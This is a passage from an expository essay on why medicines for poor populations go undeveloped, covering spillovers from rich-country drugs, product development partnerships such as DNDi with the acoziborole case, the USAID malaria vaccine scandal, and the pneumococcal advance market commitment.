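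Governments do sometimes pay for protection against diseases with no patients. Nobody has caught smallpox since 1978, yet the US government funded an antiviral drug for it, tecovirimat, in case of an attack. The FDA approved the drug in 2018 on evidence from infected animals, under a rule for diseases where human trials would be impossible or unethical. That weakens the argument that nothing useful can be done before an outbreak. The Ebola vaccine also began as a defence project, but by 2014 no large company had chosen to finish it, even though the Zaire virus had already caused many outbreaks in Africa.

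The early steps for Bundibugyo would also have been cheap. CEPI offered up to $3.2 million in 2026 to prepare and begin testing the material for manufacturing Geisbert's vaccine. Africa CDC and WHO asked in June for $518 million to respond to the outbreak, about 160 times as much. Preparing doses in advance and testing their safety in people would have saved months, whether or not the vaccine turned out to work. A wealthy government worried about Bundibugyo at home would probably have paid for these steps, but it is less likely to have had a licensed vaccine in stock.

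A vaccine alone would not have stopped the epidemic. When Ebola broke out in the same part of Congo in 2018, about 2,300 people died even though health workers gave Ervebo to more than 300,000. Of the 720 deaths that WHO recorded in the three weeks to 17 November 2026, 452 happened outside treatment centres, often before anybody had identified the patient. Vaccinating the contacts of each known patient, as was done with Ervebo, works only if health workers can find the patients and their contacts, and armed groups have made parts of the region unsafe. Still, the earlier campaign delivered Ervebo through a war zone even though it must be stored at about −70°C, so delivery problems are a poor reason for not having developed a vaccine for this epidemic.

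### Where the rival explanations hold

Difficult science remains a serious explanation for Chagas disease, to some extent for leishmaniasis, and for tuberculosis and HIV vaccines, where well-funded candidates have failed or worked only partly. More money would help with these diseases, but how much is uncertain. Difficult science doesn't explain the cases of river blindness and the West and Central African form of sleeping sickness in the 1990s, because the drugs already existed, nor does it explain the case of a Bundibugyo vaccine in its early stages.

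Small patient numbers still help explain the neglect of Bundibugyo and other viruses that cause rare, unpredictable outbreaks, and now of sleeping sickness, which has fallen below 1,000 reported cases a year. They can't explain the neglect of malaria, tuberculosis or river blindness. The Gaucher case suggests that small numbers prevent research on rare diseases mainly when each patient can also pay little.

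Weak health systems explain why people go without vaccines and drugs that already exist, such as those for measles and rabies. They explain less about the lack of research into new ones, since health workers have delivered ivermectin to remote villages and the Ebola vaccine Ervebo during a war. But a difficult treatment, such as eflornithine with its 56 infusions, reaches fewer people, and a company that anticipates this will expect fewer sales.

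Hard science, small patient numbers and poor clinics are not fully independent of money as explanations, because a rich population can often make up for them by paying more. For a disease such as Chagas, where the drugs are old and the science is hard, the historical cases are not enough to determine how much of the delay would have disappeared if the patients had been rich.

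## What poor patients gain when richer people share their needs

Poor people have gained a great deal from medicines that richer people paid to develop, so the thesis is clearly wrong if it means that markets give nothing to people who can't pay. At the end of 2025, 32.1 million people were taking drugs for HIV, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026). Most of them live in countries whose patients could never have repaid the cost of the research. Economists call this benefit a spillover, because it goes to people who did not pay for the research but share a need with those who did.

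### How the benefit spreads

Spillover is possible because research is a large one-time cost, while each extra pill costs little to make. In the worked example, disease B's 20,000 patients a year paid enough to cover $1 billion of research. Disease A's 10 million patients could pay only $5 each above production cost, so nobody developed their drug. If A's patients turned out to need the same drug as B's, the research would already be done, and treating them would take nothing away from B's patients.

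But while the patent lasts, the company decides who can afford the drug. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it earns $400 million a year above production cost at $20,000, which only B's patients can pay, or about $50 million at $5, which everyone can pay. It will choose $20,000, and A's patients will go without a pill that costs little to make.

The company could instead charge poor countries less, a practice called tiered pricing, and earn about $450 million. This works only if the cheap pills stay in the poor countries. If more than about one in eight of B's patients bought them, the company would lose more than it gained. *Equitable Access of Essential Medicines to Treat Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, describes this resale problem and criticizes the lack of tiered prices for these medicines, which HIV drugs have had. But tiered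 pricing needs rich buyers to pay the higher price, and a drug for sleeping sickness has almost none.

Cheap copies are the other main way poor patients get these medicines. Rival manufacturers can make them once the patent expires, or earlier if the patent holder licenses them to do so for particular countries. A few companies also give medicines away.

### HIV treatment

In 1996 doctors began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs that keep the virus in check, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half the following year. A year's treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 around 2000. WHO estimated that at the end of 2002 only about 50,000 of the roughly 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed treatment were receiving it.

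Most people with HIV lived in poorer countries, but the minority of patients who had money or insurance were enough to make the research profitable.

In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug HIV combination for $350 per patient a year. It could do this because India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, only on ways of making them. Other Indian companies joined in, and the price kept falling. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poorer countries with donors' money, was paying under $45 a year for a better treatment taken as one daily pill.

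The FDA approved the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2013, and American doctors still prescribe it as a first treatment. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *2025 HIV Market Report* (2025) estimates that more than 25 million adults were on HIV treatment in 2024 in the poorer countries that generic manufacturers can supply, and that 97 percent of them took combinations based on dolutegravir. Most patients in these countries therefore take much the same medicine as many Americans with HIV.

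Deaths from AIDS fell from 2.1 million in 2004 to 570,000 in 2025, according to UNAIDS, partly because fewer people caught the virus. Treatment also required money for generic drugs and nurses. Low- and middle-income countries had $17.6 billion for their HIV programmes in 2025, about 60 percent of it from their own budgets, and international funding fell by 18 percent that year. Poor patients did not have to pay for the research behind the drugs, but most still depend on a government or a donor to supply them.

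### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir, a drug from the American company Gilead, is reaching poor countries much faster. One injection protects against HIV for six months, and the drug was 100 and 96 percent effective in its two main trials, according to MSF (2026). The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025, and its American list price is $28,218 a year. Researchers think manufacturers could make a year's supply for as little as $25, according to Devex's *FDA approves new HIV prevention tool, though access questions linger*.

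In October 2024, before its drug was approved, Gilead gave six manufacturers royalty-free licenses to supply copies to 120 low- and middle-income countries. In September 2025 two of them, Dr. Reddy's and Hetero, agreed to charge about $40 a year, roughly 1/700 of the American price. New users also need four tablets to start, which will cost at most $17 under the Dr. Reddy's agreement, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2025).

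In 2026 the FDA gave the Dr. Reddy's version "tentative" approval, according to Daily Sabah's *US FDA approves generic twice-yearly HIV prevention shot*, meaning that the copy meets American standards but nobody can sell it in the United States while Gilead's patent lasts. The approval came 16 months after Gilead's own. The first generic deliveries arrived in Zambia in November 2026, according to Gilead. By contrast, Cipla's offer came about five years after combination treatment began, and most African patients waited much longer.

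Donors paid for some of this speed. Hindustan Times' *Generic HIV drug may cut cost down to $40/yr* reports that the Gates Foundation gave Hetero money in advance and guaranteed a volume of sales, and that the foundation had spent a total of more than $80 million on launching and delivering the generic. The international health agency Unitaid and its partners gave Dr. Reddy's financial and technical help. Few people have benefited so far. Gilead is supplying its own product to the worst-affected countries at no profit until the copies are plentiful, and more than 125,000 people in ten African countries have started taking it, according to allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval*. UNAIDS thinks at least 20 million people will need preventive HIV drugs by 2030.

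The licence excludes Brazil and several other middle-income countries, and Make Medicines Affordable's *Activists Demand $40-a-year Generic Price for Breakthrough HIV Prevention Drug* describes a campaign to challenge Gilead's patents there. aidsmap's *Monthly PrEP pill could be made for US$3 a year* (2026) reports that manufacturers could sell Merck's experimental monthly prevention pill profitably for about $3 a year, but that Merck's licence also excludes most of Latin America, including countries that host the final trials.

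The companies' incentives probably explain this pattern. A licence for Zambia costs Gilead very little, because Gilead could not have sold much there at a high price. Brazil has enough money to be worth keeping as a market. The poorest countries can therefore get a better deal than middle-income countries with the same need.

### Measles vaccine

American researchers developed the measles vaccine, which the United States licensed in 1963, because nearly every American child caught the disease and several hundred died of it each year. Measles was killing far more children in poor countries, where malnutrition makes it deadlier. In 1974 WHO began a programme to bring this and other childhood vaccines to every country. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in the *Lancet* in 2024 that vaccination under the programme had prevented 154 million deaths over fifty years, about 94 million of them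 through the measles vaccine.

The estimate of lives saved by measles vaccination comes from a model that compares history with a simulated world without vaccines, so it could be well off. Even if the true figure were half as large, a vaccine that Americans wanted for their own children would have saved tens of millions of lives, most of them in countries that could not have paid to develop it. The same vaccine works for children in Africa and in Ohio, and it costs well under a dollar a dose to make.

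### Ivermectin

Merck more than recovered the cost of its ivermectin research by selling the drug to farmers for their livestock. Its scientists noticed that the drug worked against a horse parasite related to the worm that causes river blindness. The company looked for a government or agency that would pay to treat people with it. When none would, it promised in 1987 to give the drug away for as long as people needed it.

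The programme gave out 170,000 treatments in 1988, and its total reached five billion in 2025, according to the Mectizan Donation Program's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026). Since 1998 the donations have also covered lymphatic filariasis, another worm infection, which can make limbs swell severely. The British company GSK donates a second drug for it. Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Niger have stopped the transmission of river blindness.

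In 2025 the programme approved 349.1 million treatments, 14 percent fewer than the year before. Angola and Mozambique suspended their requests for lack of money, while Ghana, Tanzania and Togo gave one round of river blindness treatment instead of the usual two. Part of the drop occurred because the programme postponed its decisions on Guinea and Nigeria to 2026. People still have to deliver the free drugs, and the United States had cut $114.5 million from its programme for neglected tropical diseases. WHO expected that cut to delay 47 treatment campaigns, according to an article that the Mectizan Donation Program (2025) summarises.

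Ivermectin is also an unusual spillover, since the people who paid for the research wanted a drug for their cattle. Nobody in 1975 could have predicted from the market for human medicines that river blindness would get such a good drug. Merck's gift was generous, and no competitor forced it. A company that decided otherwise would have sold the same drug only for animals.

### How long the wait can be

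In 2021, Joelle Tanguy of DNDi quoted the epidemiologist Madhukar Pai as saying that new health products reach poor countries "after a decade or two". When she wrote, the richest countries had received 87 percent of all Covid-19 vaccinations, while low-income countries, with about 9 percent of the world's people, had received 0.2 percent. Rich and poor countries had the same need for the same vaccines, but supply was short and the rich countries had ordered first.

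Older vaccines took longer to reach poor countries. In 1980, 17 years after the United States licensed a measles vaccine, only about one in six of the world's infants received one. The United States licensed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1981, but most poor countries began using one only after 2000, when the vaccine fund Gavi started to subsidise it. Babies who catch hepatitis B often carry it for life and may die of liver cancer decades later, so the delay will cause deaths for a long time.

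HIV deaths peaked in 2004, eight years after effective treatment appeared. Price was only part of the reason. South Africa's government, for instance, resisted providing the drugs for several years because President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS. But when treatment cost $10,000 a year per patient, few African governments could have treated many people even if they had wanted to.

### Would the buyer want the same product?

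What poor people receive depends on how much their needs overlap with those of richer people. One test of overlap is whether richer buyers would want the same product for themselves, as they would with dolutegravir and the measles vaccine. Having the same disease is not enough, because rich and poor people may need different products for it.

The standard example is Prevnar, the first pneumococcal conjugate vaccine, which the American company Wyeth began selling in 2000. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was then killing roughly 800,000 young children a year, almost all in poor countries. It has more than 90 strains, and each vaccine protects against only some of them. Prevnar covered the seven strains behind most serious pneumococcal disease in American children but left out strains 1 and 5, which were common in Africa and Asia.

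Wyeth had also made a nine-strain vaccine that covered strains 1 and 5. In a trial in The Gambia, reported in 2005, children who received it were 16 percent less likely to die, but Wyeth never put it on the market. Other vaccines covering those strains arrived in 2009 and 2010, after donors had promised to buy vaccines on the condition that they covered both. By then, rich countries also had reason to want a broader vaccine, because strain 19A, which Prevnar did not cover, was spreading among American children.

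HIV medicines for children show a similar mismatch. Few children in rich countries have HIV, because treating pregnant women prevents most transmission to babies. The FDA approved a single pill combining dolutegravir with two other drugs for adults in 2014, but did not approve a version that dissolves in water for small children until 2022. UNAIDS estimates that 55 percent of children with HIV were on treatment in 2025, compared with 79 percent of adults. The delay in suitable medicines explains only part of this gap, since about a third of children with HIV have not been diagnosed.

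Using adult tablets instead can be dangerous. Al-Obaidi and colleagues cite reports that between 1 and 3 percent of children aged three or under choked on tablets during deworming campaigns. Crushing the tablets doesn't always solve the problem, since children who took one older HIV combination crushed absorbed only a little over half as much of the drugs as from whole tablets. Rich countries have also been short of medicines that suit children, because children are a small market and doctors can give them adult drugs anyway. The United States eventually had to require companies to run studies in children. Such rules help a child in Malawi only if the company also wants to sell the drug in the United States.

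Poor patients may not get an affordable treatment even when richer people have the same disease. Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, affects about 100,000 Americans, but most babies with it are born in sub-Saharan Africa. In 2023 the FDA approved Casgevy, a treatment that edits the patient's own blood stem cells, at a list price of $2.2 million. Each patient also needs chemotherapy and weeks in a specialised hospital, so even with a free licence, very few people in Nigeria would get the treatment. Spillover has worked best for pills and vaccines, which are cheap to make and easy to give.

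Type III diseases occur almost only in poor countries, so patients with them very rarely benefit from sharing a need with richer people. Travellers and soldiers want some protection from malaria, but few people who can pay want a drug for sleeping sickness or leishmaniasis. DNDi's Tanguy wrote that little innovation, if any, trickles down for neglected tropical diseases. The exceptions, such as ivermectin and eflornithine, came from research with another purpose.

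Patients in rich countries can also be neglected if they are poor. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated that about 300,000 people in the United States have Chagas disease, most of them immigrants from Latin America, many without good insurance. The FDA first approved a drug for it in 2017, when it allowed benznidazole for children aged 2 to 12, more than forty years after the drug was first registered elsewhere.

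## Push funding: paying for the research

Patients with Type III diseases can rarely rely on spillovers, so somebody has to pay for research into those diseases specifically. Push funding is money that a donor pays during the research, whether or not it produces a usable medicine. The money may go to a university laboratory as a grant, to a company under a contract to run trials, or to a product development partnership, a non-profit organisation that manages drug or vaccine projects and gets companies, universities and hospitals to do most of the work.

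Push funding removes the fixed cost of research from the manufacturer's calculation. In the worked example, if donors pay the $1 billion for research on disease A, a manufacturer can sell the drug at production cost without losing money. The drug would give patients 100 million healthy years, so donors would pay $10 per healthy year.

### How a partnership works

In an ordinary drug company, managers choose the disease, shareholders lose their money if the drug fails, and the company owns the patent and sets the price. A partnership divides these roles differently. One example is DNDi, which MSF set up in 2003 with the Institut Pasteur in France and public health bodies from Brazil, India, Kenya and Malaysia. DNDi has no laboratories or factories. In 2018, it and an antibiotics partnership it had started together had 215 staff, while more than 1,000 people in other organisations worked on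 their projects, according to DNDi's *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access* (2019).

DNDi's board chooses projects on the advice of a committee of outside scientists. For each project, DNDi and its advisers write a target product profile, a list of requirements for the finished medicine that covers who the patients are, how often they take the drug, whether it needs refrigeration and what it may cost. Companies write such profiles too, but DNDi's are written for clinics with few nurses and little money.

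Donors bear the risk of failure because they pay in advance and don't get their money back if a compound turns out to be toxic. DNDi therefore has no research debt to recover from sales.

Ownership depends on the contract. Many of the compounds belong to companies, and DNDi asks them for a permanent, royalty-free licence to develop the compounds for the disease in question, preferably one that lets other manufacturers make the drug. Companies often agree because the right they give up is worth almost nothing to them. They bargain harder when patients can pay. For ravidasvir, a hepatitis C drug that had already reached late-stage trials, DNDi agreed to royalties of 4 or 7 percent of sales in countries where the owner held patents.

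The contracts also limit the price. The manufacturer may charge for production and distribution plus a reasonable margin, but not for research that grants have paid for. Under one such agreement, Sanofi sold a malaria drug combination, ASAQ, for less than $1 per adult treatment and did not patent it. By 2019 patients had received more than 500 million treatments.

### One drug from start to finish

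Even with the combination of nifurtimox and eflornithine, known as NECT, patients with advanced sleeping sickness had to stay in hospital. Doctors also had to do a spinal tap to find out whether the parasite had reached the brain. In *Bala de plata contra la enfermedad del sueño* (Catanzaro, 2026), Luis Pizarro, DNDi's director, said the ideal was a drug that patients could swallow once, whatever the stage of the disease.

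Acoziborole came from a family of boron-containing compounds that Anacor, a small Californian company, was studying for several other uses. Researchers first reported in 2010 that some of them killed trypanosomes, according to *New Drugs for Human African Trypanosomiasis*. DNDi hired another American company, Scynexis, to modify the compounds until they could enter the brain and stay there long enough to cure the disease. Cyrus Bacchi, who had shown thirty years earlier that eflornithine cured infected mice, tested the compounds in mice.

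The first human trial took place in France, in healthy volunteers of sub-Saharan African origin. *The pipeline for drugs for control and elimination of neglected tropical diseases* reports that the body took 17 days to clear half of a dose. This slow clearance makes a single dose possible.

From October 2016 to March 2019, ten hospitals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea gave 208 patients with sleeping sickness a single dose of three acoziborole tablets. *Efficacy and safety of acoziborole in patients with human African trypanosomiasis* (Betu Kumeso, Kalonji and colleagues, 2023) reports that 159 of the 167 patients with late-stage disease, or 95 percent, were well 18 months later, as were all 41 patients at earlier stages. Patients who died of any cause or were lost to follow-up counted as failures. Four patients died, and the investigators judged that the drug caused none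 of the deaths.

The trial had no control group. The European Medicines Agency had advised this design because there were too few patients left for two groups, and the investigators set the size of the trial by how many patients they could hope to find in two years. They compared their result with earlier trials of NECT, which had succeeded in 94 percent of patients. Patients in different trials may differ in ways that affect the outcome, so this comparison can't show that acoziborole is better than NECT. There is little doubt that acoziborole works, though, because the disease kills nearly everyone without treatment. A greater worry is that a trial with so few patients could miss rare side effects. A larger trial is comparing the drug with a placebo in 1,200 people who have a positive blood test but no visible parasites.

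In February 2026 a European Medicines Agency committee endorsed acoziborole for people aged 12 and over. Sanofi handled the application and will give the drug to WHO for free, allAfrica reported. In November, sixteen years after the first report on the compounds, 150 health workers in two Congolese provinces finished a course on screening, diagnosis and the new treatment (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026).

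In 2019, DNDi put the cost at €58 million, including a projected €30 million for the later trials and registration. The trial's funders included the Gates Foundation, MSF, two other foundations, and the British, German, Swiss, Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish governments.

Countries reported fewer than 600 cases of the common form of sleeping sickness in 2024, according to AP's *New sleeping sickness pill gets nod* (2026). If a company had to recover €58 million from 600 patients a year over ten years, each patient would have to pay nearly €10,000 above the cost of production. The donors were paying for the chance to end transmission among the 1.5 million people WHO considers at risk. Sleeping sickness had declined in the middle of the twentieth century, then returned after control campaigns lapsed. Monica Mugnier, who studies the parasite at Johns Hopkins University, cautioned that researchers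 still don't know everywhere it hides.

### Why the research looks so cheap

DNDi estimates that a new chemical entity costs it €60 million to €190 million, including the cost of failures. Health Policy Watch compared this with the usual industry estimate, DiMasi's figure of about $2.6 billion. The two estimates don't measure the same thing, but on those figures a partnership would be between 12 and 40 times cheaper.

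| Estimate | Counts failed projects? | Counts the return investors gave up? | Cost of one new drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNDi, acoziborole alone | No | No | €58 million |
| DNDi, typical new chemical entity | Yes, at assumed failure rates | No | €60–190 million |
| DiMasi, cash spent | Yes | No | $1.4 billion |
| DiMasi, full cost | Yes | Yes | $2.56 billion |

Nearly half of DiMasi's total is that forgone return. (The $1.4 billion includes failures in DiMasi's paper, though Sullivan describes it as leaving them out.) The partnerships' joint report, *Keeping the Promise 2023 Update* (2023), uses a fairer industry figure of €1.2 billion, about what $1.4 billion was worth in 2019. That narrows the gap to 6- to 20-fold.

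DNDi says the cost of capital doesn't apply to it because it spends grants and doesn't borrow. That is true of its accounts, but a government that gives €58 million over sixteen years could have spent the money on bed nets in the first year, so the public gives up earlier benefits by waiting.

The drugs and trials also differ. A company testing a new heart drug must often show a small improvement over good existing treatments, which can take thousands of patients in expensive hospitals. DNDi needed 208 patients for acoziborole. It also pays its staff less than half what the industry does. Its cost estimates leave out the free help it gets from companies, worth about 12.5 percent of its spending, and the cost of getting a registered drug into use.

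DNDi's allowance for failure is more optimistic than it looks. DNDi applied average success rates from a 2003 study of partnerships working on infections rather than its own record. Together, these rates imply that about 22 percent of drugs entering human trials win approval, while Sullivan's figure for the whole industry is below 10 percent. Drugs for infections do succeed more often than most, so some of the difference is real. Yet DNDi says that fexinidazole, an earlier sleeping sickness drug that cost it €55 million, met fewer failures than average, while its leishmaniasis projects have had about the usual rate of failure.

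DNDi's total budget provides a rough check. DNDi had raised more than €550 million by 2019, and the eight successful or nearly finished projects in its cost study came to about €159 million. Some of the rest was still unspent, and some was spent on helping countries adopt the treatments, but much of it must have gone on discovery work, failures and unfinished projects.

DNDi also commissioned a review from the consultants Arthur D. Little, who found its costs largely in line with what commercial contractors would charge for similar drugs and similarly small trials. That suggests the savings come mostly from the kind of project and less from non-profit thrift. If research on a drug for disease A cost €190 million, patients' own payments would cover it, so for some poor populations the obstacle may be the cost of research as much as the lack of money. But payments from people with sleeping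 sickness could not cover even €58 million.

### What the funder cannot see

Researchers usually know more than their funders about whether a project is promising, and under push funding they get paid whether or not it succeeds. A scientist with a weak idea therefore has a reason to apply for a grant and, once she has the money, little reason to report that the idea isn't working.

Kremer and Glennerster's main example in *Strong Medicine* is the malaria vaccine programme of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in the 1980s. The agency funded three research teams. Outside reviewers advised against giving two of them more money, but the official in charge of the project gave his superiors a more favourable account, and all three teams received more. In 1984 USAID announced a major breakthrough, said a vaccine should be ready for use around the world within five years, and was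 confident enough to order monkeys for the tests.

USAID spent more than $60 million and got no vaccine. Two of the three lead researchers moved grant money into private accounts, and prosecutors charged them with theft and conspiracy. The project's director took kickbacks on the contract for monkeys and pleaded guilty to accepting an illegal payment, among other offences.

The programme could have gone wrong even without the crimes. Except for the outside reviewers, whose advice USAID wasn't bound to follow, everyone who understood the science well enough to judge it was either receiving the money or had a career that depended on the result. Kremer and Glennerster concluded that push funding suits early research, when nobody can yet specify the product, and that donors should pay for results in later stages, so that teams that expect to fail have a reason to drop out.

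The partnerships respond by putting someone between the donor and the laboratory who understands the science but doesn't depend on any one project. DNDi's scientific committee is separate from the managers who run its projects. Because the staff manage several compounds at once, they can drop one and keep their jobs, which a university team with a single grant often cannot do. DNDi also registers its trials and promises to report the results, including bad ones, within a year.

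The record is some evidence that this works. DNDi and its partners had delivered 13 treatments for six diseases by early 2025, although most were new combinations or formulations of old drugs, which are less risky to develop. Malaria vaccines also did better under a partnership. GSK and PATH, with money from the Gates Foundation, took the vaccine RTS,S through its large African trials, and WHO recommended it in 2021, 37 years after USAID's announcement. Nobody knows how many bad projects the partnerships' committees stopped, or how many good ones they stopped by mistake.

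This answer works only if the partnership can move money from a failing project to a better one. In DNDi's first 15 years, 47 percent of its income came without restrictions. According to Thi Hanh Cao, its head of fundraising, donors were tying most of its income to particular diseases or drugs by 2025 (Patton, 2025, *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases*). DNDi wrote 65 reports to donors in a year. In 2019 it had claimed that it never dropped a project for financial reasons, but it sometimes delayed one until it found a grant. These delays make patients wait, and restricted grants shift the choice of what to study back toward donors.

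### Whose money it is

Governments provided 63 percent of research funding for neglected diseases in 2023, the lowest share since the G-FINDER survey began, according to Impact Global Health. Charitable foundations gave $929 million, or 22 percent, most of it from the Gates Foundation. Companies gave nearly all the rest.

The US government and the Gates Foundation together supplied two-thirds of the funding for neglected disease research in the ten years to 2016, according to Edwards (2017), *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*. The US government gave $1.5 billion in 2016, about 15 times as much as Britain, the next largest government donor.

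Donors this large also decide which diseases get research money. The United States spent 82 percent of its 2016 contribution on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, and 70 percent on basic and early-stage research, much of it through the National Institutes of Health. Funding for partnerships, which take products through the later and more expensive trials, fell 7 percent that year to the lowest level the survey had recorded. Brazil, a newer donor, recently gave DNDi $1.5 million for work on a form of leishmaniasis that is common in Brazil. Push funding does pay for research that a Congolese farmer needs, but the amount depends on the priorities of donors in Washington, Seattle or Brasília, and the farmer has no say in those priorities.

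Much of the government money comes out of aid budgets, which parliaments can cut without losing many votes. In July 2025 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated that the world's health aid would fall to about $39 billion that year, from about $80 billion in 2021. The 2021 peak included a lot of temporary spending on Covid-19, and aid had already dropped to just under $50 billion by 2024. The estimated fall of roughly $10 billion from 2024 to 2025 was mostly due to cuts by the United States.

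In January 2025 the US government ordered USAID's partners around the world to stop work. In South Africa, a consortium called BRILLIANT, which had a $45 million grant from the agency, was about a week from starting a trial of an HIV vaccine. Devpolicy Blog describes a "near-complete withdrawal" of American support and lists DNDi, TB Alliance, the Medicines for Malaria Venture and two other developers among the organisations affected, but gives no figures for what each lost. The article argues on behalf of one of the five, Medicines Development for Global Health, which wants donors to replace the money. G-FINDER has published totals only up to 2024, so the full effect on research isn't yet known.

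According to allAfrica, WHO's 2026 report on neglected tropical diseases found that the resources available for them were 30 percent below pre-pandemic levels, and that a few donors had supplied nearly 80 percent of the aid between 2018 and 2024. These figures cover treatment programmes, which are budgeted separately from research, but a new drug depends on both. Although acoziborole will be free, someone still has to pay the teams that travel from village to village testing people's blood. Catanzaro lists cuts to American and European aid among the main threats to the drug's success.

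Devpolicy Blog proposes an endowment to protect research from these swings. About 15 governments, development banks and wealthy donors would put in $2 billion each. At a return of 4 percent above inflation, the $30 billion would earn $1.2 billion a year, more than a quarter of current research spending on neglected diseases. Contributors could take their capital back after ten years.

An investor who leaves $2 billion in the fund gives up about $80 million a year in returns, so the plan costs about as much as an $80 million yearly grant. Its advantage is that a new government couldn't cancel the payment halfway through a trial. But ten years is shorter than the sixteen that acoziborole took, so the fund would have to persuade its donors to stay before many of its first drugs were ready.

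## Pull funding: paying for the result

Unlike a push funder, a donor who uses pull funding promises money in advance but pays only if a usable product appears, so a company that expects to fail has no reason to begin.

The best-known form of pull funding is the advance market commitment, which Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed in *Strong Medicine*. Donors promise to top up the price of a future vaccine if it meets a written specification. To collect the top-up, the company must agree to sell the vaccine at close to the cost of making it. The top-up replaces the patent profit that the company can't earn from poor patients. Because the promise is binding, buyers can't force the price down once the company has spent money on research.

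Countries that order the vaccine also pay a small part of the price. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments: Insights from Theory and Experience*, explain that this payment protects donors from paying for vaccines that meet the specification but that nobody wants. If health ministries won't pay their small share, they don't order the vaccine, and the donors owe nothing.

The promised payment must be large enough to cover the risk of failure. If each attempt to take a vaccine from the laboratory through its trials costs $200 million and one in ten succeeds, a company would need to expect a success to earn $2 billion above production cost before trying. It would need more to make up for the years of waiting. If the vaccine has already passed most of its trials, a much smaller payment is enough, but it funds little research.

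### The terms of the pneumococcal commitment

In 2007 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the first advance market commitment. Italy pledged the most, $635 million, and Britain pledged $485 million. The money was for vaccines against pneumococcus, which WHO then estimated was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. The vaccines had to cover the strains common in those countries, which Prevnar, the vaccine already on sale, did not.

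The scheme began in 2009 under Gavi, and UNICEF signed the contracts. Each manufacturer promised to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, out of a target of 200 million a year, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi paid that price, with a contribution from the receiving country. In return, according to Gavi, each manufacturer got a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to its share of the 200 million doses. It received this money as an extra $3.50 per dose until its share ran out.

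The British company GSK signed such a contract in March 2010, for 30 million doses a year. At the full price, it works out as follows:

- share of the target: 30 million ÷ 200 million = 15 percent
- subsidy: 15 percent of $1.5 billion = $225 million
- doses that earn the subsidy: $225 million ÷ $3.50 ≈ 64 million, out of 300 million over ten years
- total revenue: 300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1.275 billion

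GSK would earn $7 a dose on the first 64 million doses and $3.50 on the other 236 million, an average of $4.25. The special fund supplied only 18 percent of the total. Most of the rest came from Gavi's ordinary budget, which also depends on donors.

Linking the subsidy to supply gave manufacturers a stronger reason to build large factories than a flat subsidy on every dose would have. At $3.50 a dose, the $1.5 billion could subsidise about 429 million doses. If the donors had paid this on every dose until the money ran out, a single manufacturer making 30 million doses a year would have collected the whole fund in about 14 years. With a factory twice as large, it would have collected the same amount in about seven. Under the actual rule, a company that promised twice as many doses got twice the subsidy.

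In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) analyse these commitments formally and find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is. For an early idea, the commitment has to make research worthwhile. For a nearly finished vaccine, it mainly has to get a company to build enough capacity. The company needs this inducement because once it has built a factory, it is in the same weak bargaining position as a company that has already paid for research.

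Manufacturers still carried some risk, because the standard terms guaranteed purchases of only 20, 15 and 10 percent of the contracted doses in the first three years, respectively. In 2013 Pfizer, which had bought Prevnar's maker, Wyeth, agreed to cut its base price in exchange for Gavi's guarantee to pay for 80 percent of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* lists all the contracts.

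| Year signed | Manufacturer | Doses a year | Subsidy | Base price per dose at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK and Pfizer | 30 million each | $225 million each | $3.50 |
| 2011 | GSK and Pfizer | 18 million each | $135 million each | $3.50 |
| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million | $3.40 |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million | $3.40 |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
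| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

The contracts add up to 175 million doses a year and $1.3125 billion in subsidy. Later price cuts also applied to many doses under the older contracts, so GSK and Pfizer will earn less than they would have at full price.

### How many children, and how many deaths?

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Orders fell to 139 million doses in 2020, 14 percent fewer than the year before (Precision Vaccinations, 2021). India, by far the largest eligible country, didn't start until 2017, and then only in a few states.

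Coverage has since risen. *Historic Milestone*, a July 2026 statement by Secure PCV Collaborators, a group that campaigns for the vaccine, puts three-dose coverage in 2025 at 71 percent of infants worldwide and 97 percent in India. The Serum Institute, an Indian vaccine maker, now charges Gavi countries $1.55 a dose. Kremer, Levin and Snyder suggested in 2020 that a domestic supplier might persuade India to expand its programme.

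Estimates of the deaths prevented vary widely. Kremer, Levin and Snyder put the number at 700,000 by 2020. *The fight against pneumonia in five charts* (Joi, 2024), an article for Gavi, gives 1.2 million by the end of 2023, among 438 million vaccinated children. *Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* (Chen, Ang and colleagues, 2024) estimates 697,000 in 112 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2030, with a plausible range from 359,000 to 1.04 million. Of those, 517,000 are expected after 2019, which leaves only about 180,000 for 2000 to 2019.

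Several assumptions push the lower estimate down. Chen and colleagues start from a global estimate of 318,000 pneumococcal deaths among young children in 2015, less than half the figure WHO gave when the scheme began. They also allow for the spread of strains the vaccine does not cover as it suppresses the others, and assume that it prevents pneumonia less well than infections of the blood and brain. The Gates Foundation and Gavi paid for the study, so its funders had no obvious interest in a low figure. The estimate still comes from a model, which relies partly on a panel of experts for how well the vaccine prevents pneumonia.

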